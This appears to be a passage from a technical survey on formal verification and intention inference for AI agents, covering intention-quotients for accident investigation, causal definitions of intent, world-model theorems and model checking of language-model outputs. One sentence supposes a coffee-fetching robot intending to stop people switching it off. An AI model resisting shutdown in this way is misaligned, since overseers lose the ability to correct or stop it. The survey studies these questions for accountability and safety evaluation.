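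A success rate also estimates only P_π, the probability under the trained policy. Nobody has computed P_max in these environments, so an agent that succeeds in 80% of runs may be close to optimal in a difficult layout, or it may be missing an easy route.

The tests can't estimate P_π directly for goals without an end, such as never entering a forbidden zone, because these goals concern infinite runs. An agent with a small constant risk per step would pass a test of any fixed length fairly often, but would eventually break the rule with probability 1. Guo and colleagues ran tasks with such goals for ten times the length of the training episodes and counted how often the agent entered a forbidden zone. With the simulated robot, GenZ-LTL did so in 3% to 7% of runs and DeepLTL in 13% to 39%. On the letter grid, GenZ-LTL's violation rate rounded to 0%.

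## Judging whether an agent acted towards an outcome (2023–2025)

Planners and learning agents start with a goal and look for a policy. After an accident, an investigator instead starts with the policy and the outcome, and tries to determine whether the agent was acting towards that outcome.

Plain LTL isn't enough to judge whether an agent acted towards an outcome. Suppose a self-driving car has hit a pedestrian, and let S be the set of collision states. Reach(S) is true of the recorded run whether the car aimed at the pedestrian or skidded on ice. But the probability of Reach(S) under the car's policy may differ between the two cases, and Cano Córdoba and colleagues use this difference as evidence about intention.

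Unlike some older kinds of agent, an agent with a learned policy doesn't store its intentions explicitly in its code, so an investigator can't read them there. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore treat an intention as a set of states that the agent acts to reach, and measure how close its policy comes to the best policy for reaching them.

### Scope of agency and intention-quotient

The investigator first chooses a set Π of policies to compare with the agent's policy π. A model checker then computes three probabilities of Reach(S) from each state s: the highest over Π, the lowest over Π, and the probability under π. Two numbers follow from these:

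scope of agency: σ(s) = P_max(s) − P_min(s)

intention-quotient: ρ(s) = (P_π(s) − P_min(s)) / (P_max(s) − P_min(s))

The scope is how much difference the choice of policy can make, and the quotient is where the agent's own policy falls within that range.

An agent whose only goal was to reach S, and which knew its environment perfectly, would have a quotient of 1 in every state. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis that develops the method further, gives three reasons why a real agent's quotient might be lower. Its training may have stopped too early, it may be balancing S against other goals, or it may have trained in an environment slightly different from the investigator's model.

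For a run τ with n states, the scope is the plain average of the scopes of its states. The quotient is an average weighted by scope, so states where the agent had more influence count for more:

σ(τ) = (1/n) Σ σ(s)

ρ(τ) = Σ σ(s)ρ(s) / Σ σ(s)

Since σ(s)ρ(s) = P_π(s) − P_min(s), the second formula divides the sum of P_π − P_min along the run by the sum of P_max − P_min.

The verdict depends on three thresholds, an upper and a lower one for the quotient and one for the scope:

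| Scope of the run | Quotient of the run | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| at or above its threshold | at or above the upper threshold | evidence of intentional behaviour |
| at or above its threshold | at or below the lower threshold | evidence of non-intentional behaviour |
| at or above its threshold | in between | not enough evidence |
| below its threshold | any | not enough evidence |

Cano Córdoba suggests adjusting the thresholds to the standard of proof, since a criminal conviction requires stronger evidence than a civil claim.

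### Counterfactual runs

When the recorded run is inconclusive, the method adds similar runs. An expert can propose them, for example by asking what would have happened on a dry road. A program can also generate them by varying selected features of the scenario within set ranges, or by searching for runs whose states are close to the original ones under some distance measure.

In the thesis, the program keeps the sequence of events, such as the positions and speeds, and varies the surroundings. (The paper calls the features to vary "integral" and the thesis calls them "peripheral", which can confuse anyone who reads both.)

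Each new run must be possible in the MDP and end in S, like the original, but the agent's own policy need not be able to produce it. The investigator puts the agent in each state of the run and asks how likely the agent would be to reach S from there.

The program adds runs in batches and averages their scopes and quotients with those of the original. It stops when the averages give a verdict or when it reaches a limit on the number of runs.

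### The car and the pedestrian

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried the method on a simulated accident. A car drives along a slippery road towards a crosswalk, where a parked truck blocks its view, and hits a pedestrian who is crossing. The car can brake, accelerate or coast at speeds up to 5 m/s, but braking and accelerating may have no effect on the slippery stretch. The pedestrian moves at random but prefers the crosswalk and tends to avoid the car. The MDP has about 120,000 states and 400,000 transitions, and according to the thesis each call to the model checker generally took less than a second.

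The thresholds were 0.25 and 0.75 for the quotient and 0.5 for the scope. The recorded run had a quotient of 0.73 and a scope of only 0.18, so there was no verdict. The program then varied where and how slippery the road was, how careful the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there. It added five runs at a time, and these are the averages over five repetitions of the whole procedure:

| Runs, including the original | Quotient | Scope | Time (seconds) |
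|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 53 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 147 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 227 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 318 |

With 21 runs, both numbers were high enough for a verdict of intentional behaviour.

This verdict is stronger evidence of how the agent tends to behave than of its part in the accident. The original run is one of 21, and its scope is still 0.18, meaning that on that road, with that truck, the choice of policy changed the probability of a collision by 18 percentage points on average. The other 20 runs show that the car tends to drive at pedestrians when it has more control, but they can't show that its choices made much difference in the original run.

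Cano Córdoba and colleagues also compared three drivers in the same scenario. The thesis explains how they designed each one:

| Driver | Runs | Quotient | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| drives to the end of the street and hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The quotients rank the three drivers in the right order, with large differences between them. The drivers were almost impossible to tell apart from the recorded run alone, but a single counterfactual run with a high scope separated them clearly. The demonstration covers only one scenario, and the researchers wrote the drivers and the recorded run by hand. Cano Córdoba says a thorough validation would ask people to judge the drivers' intentions and compare their answers with the quotients.

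### What counted as a collision

The paper defines the collision states with this formula, where (x_c, y_c) is the position of the car in metres and (x_p, y_p) that of the pedestrian:

|x_p − x_c| ≤ 5 ∨ |y_p − y_c| ≤ 5

The researchers can't have meant the "or" in the formula. The road runs along the x-axis for 60 metres. If the car is in the middle of the road, at y = 8, the second half of the formula is true whenever the pedestrian's y is between 3 and 13, even if they are crossing 50 metres away. The first half is true whenever the car drives past someone on the pavement. Almost any ordinary drive would then include a "collision" that the driver could do little to avoid, which is hard to reconcile with average scopes of 0.5 and above.

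The formula was probably meant to have "and" instead of "or", and the experiments probably used "and". But the thesis repeats the "or", so anyone who reimplements the study from either text will get the wrong set S.

Even with "and", S contains every state in which the car and the pedestrian are within 5 metres of each other in both directions. That includes near misses, so a high quotient is evidence that the car tries to get close to the pedestrian, but not necessarily to hit them.

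### Low and middling quotients

The thesis proves that avoiding S has the same scope as reaching S, and that the quotient for avoiding S is 1 minus the quotient for reaching it. The cautious driver's quotient is 0.14 for reaching S, so it is 0.86 for avoiding S. "Non-intentional" is too weak a name for a quotient near 0, which is evidence that the agent was trying to avoid S. An agent that doesn't care about S could have any quotient, depending on what its other goals lead it to do.

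Cano Córdoba suggests that negligence and recklessness produce middling quotients, as with the driver that ignores the pedestrian. Inferring negligence or recklessness from a middling quotient is less safe, because an agent that tosses a coin between the best and worst policies for reaching S also has a quotient of 0.5, and an agent that wants to reach S but is bad at it might too. The label is also misleading for the reckless driver, since 100 runs with a scope of 0.64 gave plenty of evidence, all consistent with a quotient near 0.53.

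The thesis also defines an agent as committed to S along a run if, from some state onwards, its quotient stays above a threshold whenever S is neither almost impossible nor almost certain. This condition has the form F G, which is a strong requirement on an infinite run. On a finite run it only concerns the last state, because "from some state onwards" can mean "in the last state". If the run ends in S, then S is certain in that state, so the condition holds automatically. A driver whose run ends in a collision therefore always counts as committed to that collision. Fixing the starting state in advance would solve the problem.

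### Which policies belong in the comparison?

The robot that can dash, be careful or wait shows how much depends on Π. Its policies reach t with probabilities 0.9, 1 and 0. Suppose it always dashes, and an investigator asks whether it was trying to reach t:

| Policies compared | P_min | P_max | Scope in s | Quotient of dashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dash, careful, wait | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| dash, careful | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

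The robot is the same in both rows, but its available alternatives differ. Dashing is a determined attempt to reach t compared with waiting, but it is the worst available way to get there if waiting isn't an option.

The scope threshold gives some protection. In the second row the scope is far below 0.5, so the investigator gets no verdict instead of the opposite one. With the thresholds from the car study, leaving policies out of Π can cancel a verdict but never reverse it. Evidence of intentional behaviour requires P_π to be within 0.25 of P_max, while evidence of non-intentional behaviour requires P_π to be at least 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 below P_max. Leaving policies out can't raise P_max, so it can't turn the first verdict into the second. The same argument with P_min shows that it can't turn the second into the first.

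Two investigators who leave out different policies can still reach opposite conclusions. Suppose dashing reached t half the time. An investigator who compares it only with waiting gets a quotient of 1 and a scope of 0.5, which is evidence that the robot was trying to reach t. If another compares it only with being careful, the scope is the same but the quotient is 0, which is evidence that the robot wasn't trying to reach t. Comparing all three policies gives a quotient of 0.5, which supports neither conclusion.

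In the car study, Π excludes policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. This seems reasonable, because a car that never moves hits no one, so including such a policy would lower P_min and make ordinary driving look more like an attempt to hit people. But the exclusion also helps the manufacturer, and excluding other cautious policies would tend to help it further. Excluding the most dangerous policies would have the opposite effect.

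Choosing Π partly means judging how the agent could reasonably have been expected to behave, which a model checker can't do. Cano Córdoba recommends that everyone involved agree on the thresholds beforehand. They should probably agree on Π too, since it can matter more than the thresholds.

Π must contain the agent's own policy, as the thesis requires. If the robot always waits and the investigator excludes waiting from Π, the robot's quotient is (0 − 0.9) / 0.1 = −9, which is meaningless.

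### When choices don't matter

If every policy in Π has the same chance of reaching S from a given state, the scope at that state is 0 and the quotient is 0/0. This happens in the last state of every run the method analyses, because the run has already reached S.

The problem is easy to fix for averages, because a state where the scope is 0 adds nothing to either total in the formula for ρ(τ) and can be left out. If the scope is 0 throughout the run, it is below the threshold needed for a verdict.

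But an agent can intend an outcome it has no influence over. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, discuss a standard example from the literature on causation. Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy would have, and the bottle would have shattered anyway. If we treat Billy as part of the environment, Suzy's scope is 0, although she may well have meant to break the bottle.

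Actions that are unlikely to succeed raise a similar difficulty. A surgeon who operates because surgery gives a dying patient a 10% chance of survival clearly intends to save the patient. The quotient for survival is 1, but the scope is 0.1, so the car study's thresholds yield no verdict.

### What the agent knew

The quotient can misjudge intent because it depends on the true state of the world rather than on what the agent believes. Suppose an agent has to open one of two doors, can't tell which one hides a hazard, and always opens the left one. If the hazard is on the left and the state records this, then P_max is 1, P_min is 0, and the agent has a quotient of 1 for reaching the hazard. Its behaviour therefore looks intentional, even though it reached the hazard by bad luck.

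Counterfactual runs help here. With the hazard on the right, the same policy has a quotient of 0, so the average is 0.5. However, the scope is still too high, because it compares the agent with policies that know where the hazard is. The car study may have this problem too, since the definitions let the best and worst policies use the pedestrian's position while the truck hides it. The investigator could fix this by restricting Π to policies that use only what the agent could observe, but computing P_max and P_min would then be much harder.

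Counterfactual runs don't help when the false belief is systematic. Cano Córdoba imagines a car that misreads speed limits of 30 km/h as 80. In slow zones it accelerates to 80, and every test there will suggest that it speeds on purpose, although it is trying to obey the limit. He replies that, for other road users, the car is functionally equivalent to one that speeds intentionally. That is a good reason to take the car off the road, but a weaker one to treat its manufacturer like one that programmed a car to speed, and the method was originally meant to distinguish such cases. The paper is more careful and claims only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because the agent's beliefs are missing.

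### When the model is wrong

All three probabilities come from a model of the environment, which may be inaccurate. The scope threshold limits the effect of small errors. An error of 0.02 in P_π changes the quotient by 0.02/σ, which is 0.04 if the scope σ is 0.5 but 0.4 if it is 0.05. Errors in P_max and P_min also have less effect when the scope is large.

There is no such limit for errors caused by leaving something out of the model. If the car's brakes can fail and the model omits this, the driver may appear to have had control that it never had. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a model of everything relevant to the accident, and that often no such model exists. They hope better simulators will help.

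The method also requires the agent to be expressed as a policy over the states of the MDP. If the agent is a neural network that takes camera images as input, someone has to translate it into such a policy first, at least for the states that matter.

### Side effects

The deepest objection is that a policy can be the best way to reach S even if the agent doesn't care about S. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He knew this would happen, but it wasn't why he lit the fire. If the fire is certain to bring about both outcomes, and neither can happen without it, then Bob has a quotient of 1 and a scope of 1 for each, so analysing Reach(S) doesn't distinguish the outcome he acted for from the side effect.

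The same problem arises with the robot. Its dead end, d, is a side effect of dashing, but no other policy is more likely to reach d, so dashing has a quotient of 1 for reaching it. Only the scope of 0.1 prevents the conclusion that the robot was trying to reach d.

One reply is that counterfactual runs can separate the two outcomes. If Alice had parked in the next street, Bob would still have burned down his garage. His chance of destroying her car would have been 0, although he could have gone and set fire to it there. Averaging over such runs lowers the quotient for the car and leaves the quotient for the insurance money at 1. This only works if someone thinks of moving the car, and the thesis's program might never generate such a run, because it keeps the positions of those involved and varies the surroundings. For some side effects, no realistic change separates them from the goal.

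### Intention in causal models

Other researchers define intention by what the agent would have done if its action had made no difference to the outcome. They use *causal models*, which are sets of equations for how each variable depends on others. They can then change one equation and work out what follows.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the agent has a utility function and beliefs, represented as probabilities over causal models, and that it maximises expected utility. Roughly, they say that an agent that performs an action intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had the action not affected whether the outcome occurred.

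This definition distinguishes two versions of the trolley problem. In the first, pulling a lever diverts a trolley from five people onto a side track, where it kills one man. In the second, the side track loops back to the main track, and the trolley stops before reaching the five only because it hits the man. In both versions, pulling the lever has a quotient of 1 and a scope of 1 for the man's death. But in the first version the agent would pull the lever even if the man were going to die anyway, so it doesn't intend his death. In the second, hitting the man saves the five, and without that effect the agent would have no reason to pull the lever.

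Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define a degree of blameworthiness, which is closely related to the quotient. For an action a and an alternative a′, they take the amount by which a makes the outcome more likely than a′ does, or 0 if it doesn't. They reduce this if a′ would have cost the agent more:

blame relative to a′ = max(0, P(outcome | a) − P(outcome | a′)) × (N − extra cost of a′) / N

N is larger than any of the costs, and costs matter less as N increases. The blame for a is the highest value over all alternatives. The blame equals P_π − P_min, which is the scope multiplied by the quotient, if costs are ignored, the actions are the policies in Π, and the agent's beliefs match the MDP.

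The cost term reduces the weight of unreasonable alternatives instead of excluding them from Π. Suppose N = 10, driving raises the probability of a collision by 0.2 compared with leaving the car parked, and staying parked costs 9 more than driving. The blame relative to parking is then 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so parking still counts, but only a little. Someone still has to choose the costs and N, but these choices are at least visible in the result.

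Ward and colleagues build on this work but criticise its definition of intention, which implies that an agent may intend outcomes it doesn't believe it can influence. Under their definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too. Suppose Bob burns down a garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money because he would no longer want to light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

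An investigator could apply the same test to the robot by supposing that waiting also took it to t whenever dashing would have. If waiting then became as good for the robot as dashing, the robot had been dashing in order to reach t. If it still preferred to dash, it must have had some other reason, such as getting away from s quickly.

The definition also treats the means to a goal as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to stop people switching it off, because it could skip either step if the result were guaranteed. The quotient would usually be high for these outcomes too, but it would be equally high for any side effect that always accompanied them.

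Two refinements deal with cases that a single set S doesn't capture. Someone may donate to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, even though no single reason would be enough. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a smallest set of outcomes that, if they happened anyway, would together make not donating just as good. This set includes all three benefits but not the charity's newsletter. They treat circumstances in the same way, so a spy who sends signals to lure submarines into a minefield doesn't intentionally cause the loss of one that missed the signal and sailed in by chance.

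These definitions handle side effects and beliefs better than the quotient does, but the investigator needs more information, either the agent's utility and beliefs or observations of how its behaviour adapts when the environment changes. Ward and colleagues prove that a purely behavioural version agrees with the original if the agent is robustly optimal and changes its behaviour only to gain utility. Learned agents often don't meet these conditions. The definitions also cover only a single decision, although choosing a whole policy can count as one.

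Accident investigators could first use the quotient to identify which outcomes deserve attention, since it needs no theory of what the agent wants. They could then change the environment, as Ward and colleagues describe, to test whether one of those outcomes is a goal or a side effect.

### Intentions inside a logic

Another approach is to include intentions in the logic itself. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* adds operators for belief, goal, intention, probability and payoff to CTL\*, a logic that combines the features of LTL and CTL. Intention is a basic notion in the resulting logic, and a model has to specify which possible worlds are compatible with the agent's intentions. The logic therefore suits descriptions of agents whose intentions someone already knows.

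Motamed, Alechina and colleagues, in *A Probabilistic Finite Temporal Logic for Policies and Intentions*, also start from known intentions, but they ask whether it makes sense for an agent to hold them. In their logic, an intention is an action paired with the time the agent means to perform it. The agent can carry out a set of intentions with confidence θ if some policy performs all the actions at their intended times with probability at least θ.

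Suppose the robot intends to dash now and pick up a parcel in the next step, and it can only pick up the parcel at t. Dashing gets it there in time with probability 0.9, so it can carry out this plan with confidence 0.9 but not 0.95. Motamed and colleagues call a set of intentions coherent with the agent's beliefs if there is a model in which the beliefs are true and the agent can carry out the intentions with the required confidence. Their logic covers only a fixed number of future steps, and they prove that a program can always decide whether a given model satisfies a formula and whether any model does.

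Motamed and colleagues start with an intention and check whether a suitable policy exists for it. This complements the work on accidents, in which Cano Córdoba and colleagues infer an intention from a policy. A high P_max means that an intention is feasible, but not that the agent has it.

### When only the behaviour is visible

After a real accident, the manufacturer may refuse to hand over the agent's policy. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) measure intentions from observed behaviour, without access to the agent's program or rewards. The investigator describes the world with a few simple facts, then uses the observations to estimate how often the agent takes each action in each situation and what happens next. These estimates form a graph of the agent's behaviour. The investigator then proposes desires the agent might have, and the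 method calculates a number for the agent's intention to fulfil each one at any moment.

This removes the need for a policy on a ready-made MDP, but the result then depends on the investigator's choice of facts and desires. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between how easy an explanation is to understand and how reliable it is, and provide measures of both so that the investigator can revise the description. Any method that relies on observation also has difficulty with rare situations. An investigator may have thousands of hours of ordinary driving to learn from, but very few moments in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a truck.

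## Analysing trained agents with temporal logic (2025–2026)

Calculating an intention-quotient requires a model of the agent's environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) show how to work out such a model from the agent's policy and goals. They prove that if an agent does well enough on a wide range of temporal goals, its policy must encode the transition probabilities of its environment.

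### Success relative to the best policy

The goals are simple LTL formulas. A basic goal is to be in one of a set of states, possibly while taking a particular action, either now, in the next step or eventually. A sequential goal lists basic goals to achieve in order, and its depth is the length of the list. A composite goal joins sequential goals with "or". For example, a maintenance robot's goal may be either to repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or to find an engineer and then raise the alarm. The class has no operator G, so it excludes goals such as staying safe forever or returning to base repeatedly without end.

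Suppose a robot has to reach the kitchen eventually and be in the office one step later. Under F(kitchen ∧ X office), it could leave the kitchen by the wrong door any number of times and try again. Richens and colleagues instead write this sequential goal as (¬kitchen) U (kitchen ∧ X office), which requires the robot to be in the office one step after it first reaches the kitchen.

An agent in this setting receives a goal and chooses its actions accordingly, like the instruction-following agents discussed earlier. The requirement is that, for every composite goal ψ of depth n or less,

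P_π(ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × P_max(ψ)

where δ is a failure rate between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.2, the agent must succeed at least 80% as often as the best possible policy.

Plain LTL can't express this requirement, because an LTL formula is true or false of a single run. Neither can PLTL. For example, the robot that always dashes reaches t with probability 0.9. Suppose δ is 0.05. If the robot could have been careful, P_max(F t) is 1, so it needs to reach t with probability 0.95 and fails. If its only actions are dashing and waiting, P_max(F t) is 0.9, so it needs only 0.855 and passes. The robot's Markov chain is the same in both cases, so any PLTL formula has the same truth value in both.

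In a known MDP, a designer can calculate P_max and write the threshold as a number, but each goal, starting state and environment needs a new number. The relative bound adjusts to difficulty automatically, but it permits a very low success rate when a goal is nearly impossible. If the best policy succeeds in 10% of runs, an agent with δ = 0.2 can fail in 92% and still meet the bound.

### The world-model theorem

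A world model, in this work, is an estimate of every transition probability. Let p be the true probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. If an agent meets the relative bound for all composite goals up to depth n, where n is above 1, then its policy determines an estimate p̂ with

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.5, depth 101 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most √(0.5/80), or about 0.08, so the estimate lies between 0.42 and 0.58. At depth 401 the bound halves to about 0.04. Even an agent that performs badly must encode a good model if it keeps up that performance on long enough goals. For example, with δ = 0.9 and depth 10,001, the error is at most about 0.022.

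The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose an investigator wants to estimate p from the agent's choices, and gives it this goal:

- either start with action a, and then arrive in s′ on at most k out of m attempts at taking a in s;
- or start with a different action, b, and then arrive in s′ on more than k out of m attempts.

Both options require the agent to return to s and take action a there m times, so it can't influence how many attempts succeed. Its only real decision is the first action, which commits it to one of the two outcomes. A perfect agent picks the likelier one. With ten attempts and p = 0.3, the probabilities are:

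| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Choice of a perfect agent | Choices allowed when δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | more than k | more than k |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than k | more than k |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | more than k | either |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | at most k | either |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most k | at most k |

The investigator raises k until the agent switches to "at most k". A perfect agent switches at k = 3, which gives the estimate 3/10. An agent with δ = 0.5 may switch anywhere from 2 to 4, so the estimate may range from 0.2 to 0.4. Each attempt takes two subgoals, one to return to s and take a, and another for the result. The opening action takes one more, so a depth of 101 allows 50 attempts.

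The proof needs only these goals, so an agent can be bad at everything else and still encode the model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) points out that they test only whether the agent can tell which of two random events is more likely, not whether it can move around intelligently. This makes the theorem less surprising than it sounds, because asking an agent, for every k, whether more than k successes are likely is more or less asking it for p directly. It would be surprising if an agent that had never trained on such goals still got them right.

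Richens and colleagues use "contain" to mean only that someone can extract a model from the policy. The theorem shows this, but it does not show that the agent uses a model to plan.

### One-step goals and rare events

Agents that pursue only one-step goals don't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states in the next step", its policy gives no bound on any single transition probability, except that it lies between 0 and 1. For the goal X t, the robot should dash if dashing succeeds with probability 0.9 and being careful with 0.5, but also if the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01. We can therefore infer from its choice which action is more likely to succeed, but not the probability that either will.

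The theorem's bound is also weak for rare transitions, which are often the most important ones for safety. For p = 0.001, with depth 101 and δ = 0.2, the error can be as large as 0.005, five times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the bound even if its policy doesn't reflect that an action causes an accident once in a thousand attempts.

### Tests and assumptions

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to make them more capable. At every level of training and every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The method still recovered models with low average error. This error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which the agent's *average*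 failure rate was at most 0.04. The result is encouraging because real agents will rarely meet a worst-case bound, but the test environment was much smaller than the ones they work in.

The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed transition probabilities, an agent that sees the full state and has at least two actions, and a deterministic policy. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, because the proof requires that the agent be able to return to s after every attempt. This excludes the robot with its dead end, the hub where a trip can end in disaster, and any other environment with irreversible accidents.

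*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* relaxes two of these assumptions by extending the result to randomised policies and partially observed environments. However, if observation is so limited that every state looks the same to the agent, the best policies don't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover the probabilities from the policies.

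### Certifying one transition at a time

Requiring one δ to hold for every goal is a more serious problem. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers agents whose action depends only on the goal and the current state. It proves that, for every δ below 1, any such agent that is not optimal violates the relative bound on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls multiply across the stages of a task. An agent that completes each stage 99% as often as the best policy would succeeds only 79% as often over 23 stages, which violates the bound for δ = 0.2.

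This suggests that using deeper goals may not always give an investigator a more accurate model, since δ may rise with the depth. The result is consistent with the original theorem, which fixes the depth in advance.

Lu and colleagues therefore look at one transition at a time. They use goals whose best probability of success depends on that transition alone, and the agent has to do well only on those. They also change the question. Instead of "at most k or more than k", the agent chooses between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. In m attempts, r + 1 successes are likelier than r if p is above (r + 1)/(m + 1), so each answer places p on one side of a known point. With δ below 0.5, the error is at most

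1 / (2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

Here m is the number of attempts, as in the algorithm that Lu and colleagues give. For p = 0.5, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Attempts | δ | Bound of Richens and colleagues | Bound of Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.013 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.079 | 0.100 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.0071 | 0.0027 |
| 5,000 | 0.2 | 0.0079 | 0.083 |

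The new bound is much tighter for a nearly perfect agent. For a weaker agent it can be looser, because the new bound's second term doesn't shrink with more attempts. Lu and colleagues report bounds of 0.67% for their method and 5.31% for the older one at n = 100. They seem to use n for the number of attempts in one formula and for the depth in the other. With 100 attempts in both, the older bound would be about 3.7%, still far higher than the new one.

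To certify a transition with the new method, the investigator must already know its true probability, or have a good estimate from a simulator or logs, and check it against the agent's choices. Investigators can therefore use the method to audit what an agent knows about a familiar environment, but they can't use the agent to explore an unfamiliar one. Lu and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can't replace this check, because if an agent falls short on a set of goals, they can construct a different environment in which the same policy meets the bound and may be nearly optimal.

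However, an investigator may want to know what world the agent imagines. Richens and colleagues note that if an agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, their method recovers that model, even if the model is wrong. The intention-quotient does not provide this information about the agent's beliefs.

Lu and colleagues tried their method in a maze with 625 states. They put a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but often got stuck in loops when it had to write on the paper. This agent planned its route on a model estimated from data, so the experiment shows that certification finds the reliable parts of a model, but does not show that agents trained in other ways have a model.

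### Learning a formula that separates two policies

Roy and colleagues' program, PriTL, looks for a short description of how policies behave differently, which a designer can't get from a table of transition probabilities. It takes two sets of Markov chains, for example from good and bad policies in the same environment, and searches for the smallest combination of PLTL formulas that is true of every chain in the first set and false of every chain in the second.

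The search has three parts:

1. It lists LTL formulas in order of size and skips those that only repeat a simpler one, such as F F p. The experiments allow at most two levels of nested temporal operators.
2. PRISM calculates the probability of each formula in every chain. If the lowest probability in the good set exceeds the highest in the bad set by more than 0.05, the program puts a threshold halfway between them.
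3. If no single formula works, the program combines the most promising ones with "and" or "or".

Suppose the good set contains only the robot that is always careful, and the bad set only the one that always dashes. Several formulas of the smallest useful size separate them. The probability of F t is 1 for the first robot and 0.9 for the second, so P>0.95[F t] would do, and P>0.95[G ¬d] would do equally well. But when formulas are equally short, PriTL returns the one with the largest gap. The careful robot is still in s after one step with probability 0.5 and the dashing robot with probability 0, so the result is

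P>0.25[X s]

This formula is correct and separates the two policies perfectly, but it doesn't express the reason for preferring the first one. A learned formula describes a difference between two sets of policies, and that difference may not be the goal of either set.

The main tests used Frozen Lake, a standard 8 × 8 grid of slippery ice with two campsites, a and b, and several holes, h. The agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. For each row of the table, Roy and colleagues trained ten policies on the full task and ten on weaker versions of it:

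| Good policies learned | Bad policies learned | Formula found | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| F a ∧ G ¬h | F a | P>0.76[G ¬h] | 1.8 |
| F a ∧ G ¬h | F a, or G ¬h | P>0.76[¬h U a] | 3.4 |
| F G a ∧ G ¬h | F a ∧ G ¬h | P>0.49[F G a] or P>0.49[G F a] | 4.9 |
| G F a ∧ G F ¬a ∧ G ¬h | F G a ∧ G ¬h | P>0.5[G F ¬a] | 3.9 |
| F a ∧ F b ∧ G ¬h | one campsite only, avoiding holes | P>0.5[F a] ∧ P>0.99[F b] | 24.1 |

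In the first row, both sets of policies reach campsite a, so the formula includes only the holes. An LTL formula without a probability could not reliably express this difference, because on slippery ice a good policy may fall into a hole and a bad one may avoid the holes by luck. The thresholds are midpoints between the two sets, not requirements that anyone chose, and would move if the sets changed.

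PriTL can also omit an important part of a task. In a second test, the good policies achieved a task with probability at least 0.95 and the bad ones with probability between 0.5 and 0.9. For the task F(a ∧ F b), a sample of ten policies gave P>0.97[F b]. Larger samples gave P>0.94[F a] ∧ P>0.97[F b], which includes both campsites but not their order. The order apparently wasn't needed to distinguish the good policies from the bad ones in these samples.

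The search is exhaustive within its limits, so failing to find a formula is also informative. Roy and colleagues compared two versions of a protocol in which parties A and B exchange secrets. With few secrets, PriTL found that B is more likely to learn A's secrets first in one version than in the other, and the threshold rose from 0.88 to 0.97 as they added secrets. With six or more pairs of secrets, it found no formula, so no formula within the size limit differed in probability between the versions by more than 0.05 in the direction the program looks for.

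The method requires the exact Markov chain of each policy, and the chains for each row of the table had only about 1,000 to 3,000 states in total. Model checking took almost all the running time.

### Language models: one state for every piece of text

A language model also produces a Markov chain, but an enormous one. The model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If a state is the prompt together with all the tokens so far, these are the chain's transition probabilities. The next step depends only on the current state, because the state contains the whole history. Reach(S) is then the property that the text enters a set of states S, such as those that contain a harmful answer.

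There are too many of these states to enumerate. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 4 × 10³⁷ texts of eight tokens, while the model checkers discussed earlier handle one or two million states.

In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) explore only the most likely continuations of a text. At each state, their method keeps the smallest number of tokens whose combined probability reaches α, up to a maximum of k tokens, and it stops after a fixed number of steps. They applied it to properties such as bias, copyright violation and text quality.

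*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of tree to measure how likely a model is to produce harmful text. A second language model judges the text at the end of each branch, and the probability of the discarded branches goes to a separate "unknown" state. The total probability of the branches judged harmful is therefore a lower bound on the probability that the judge would call the model's text harmful. Adding the probability of "unknown" gives an upper bound.

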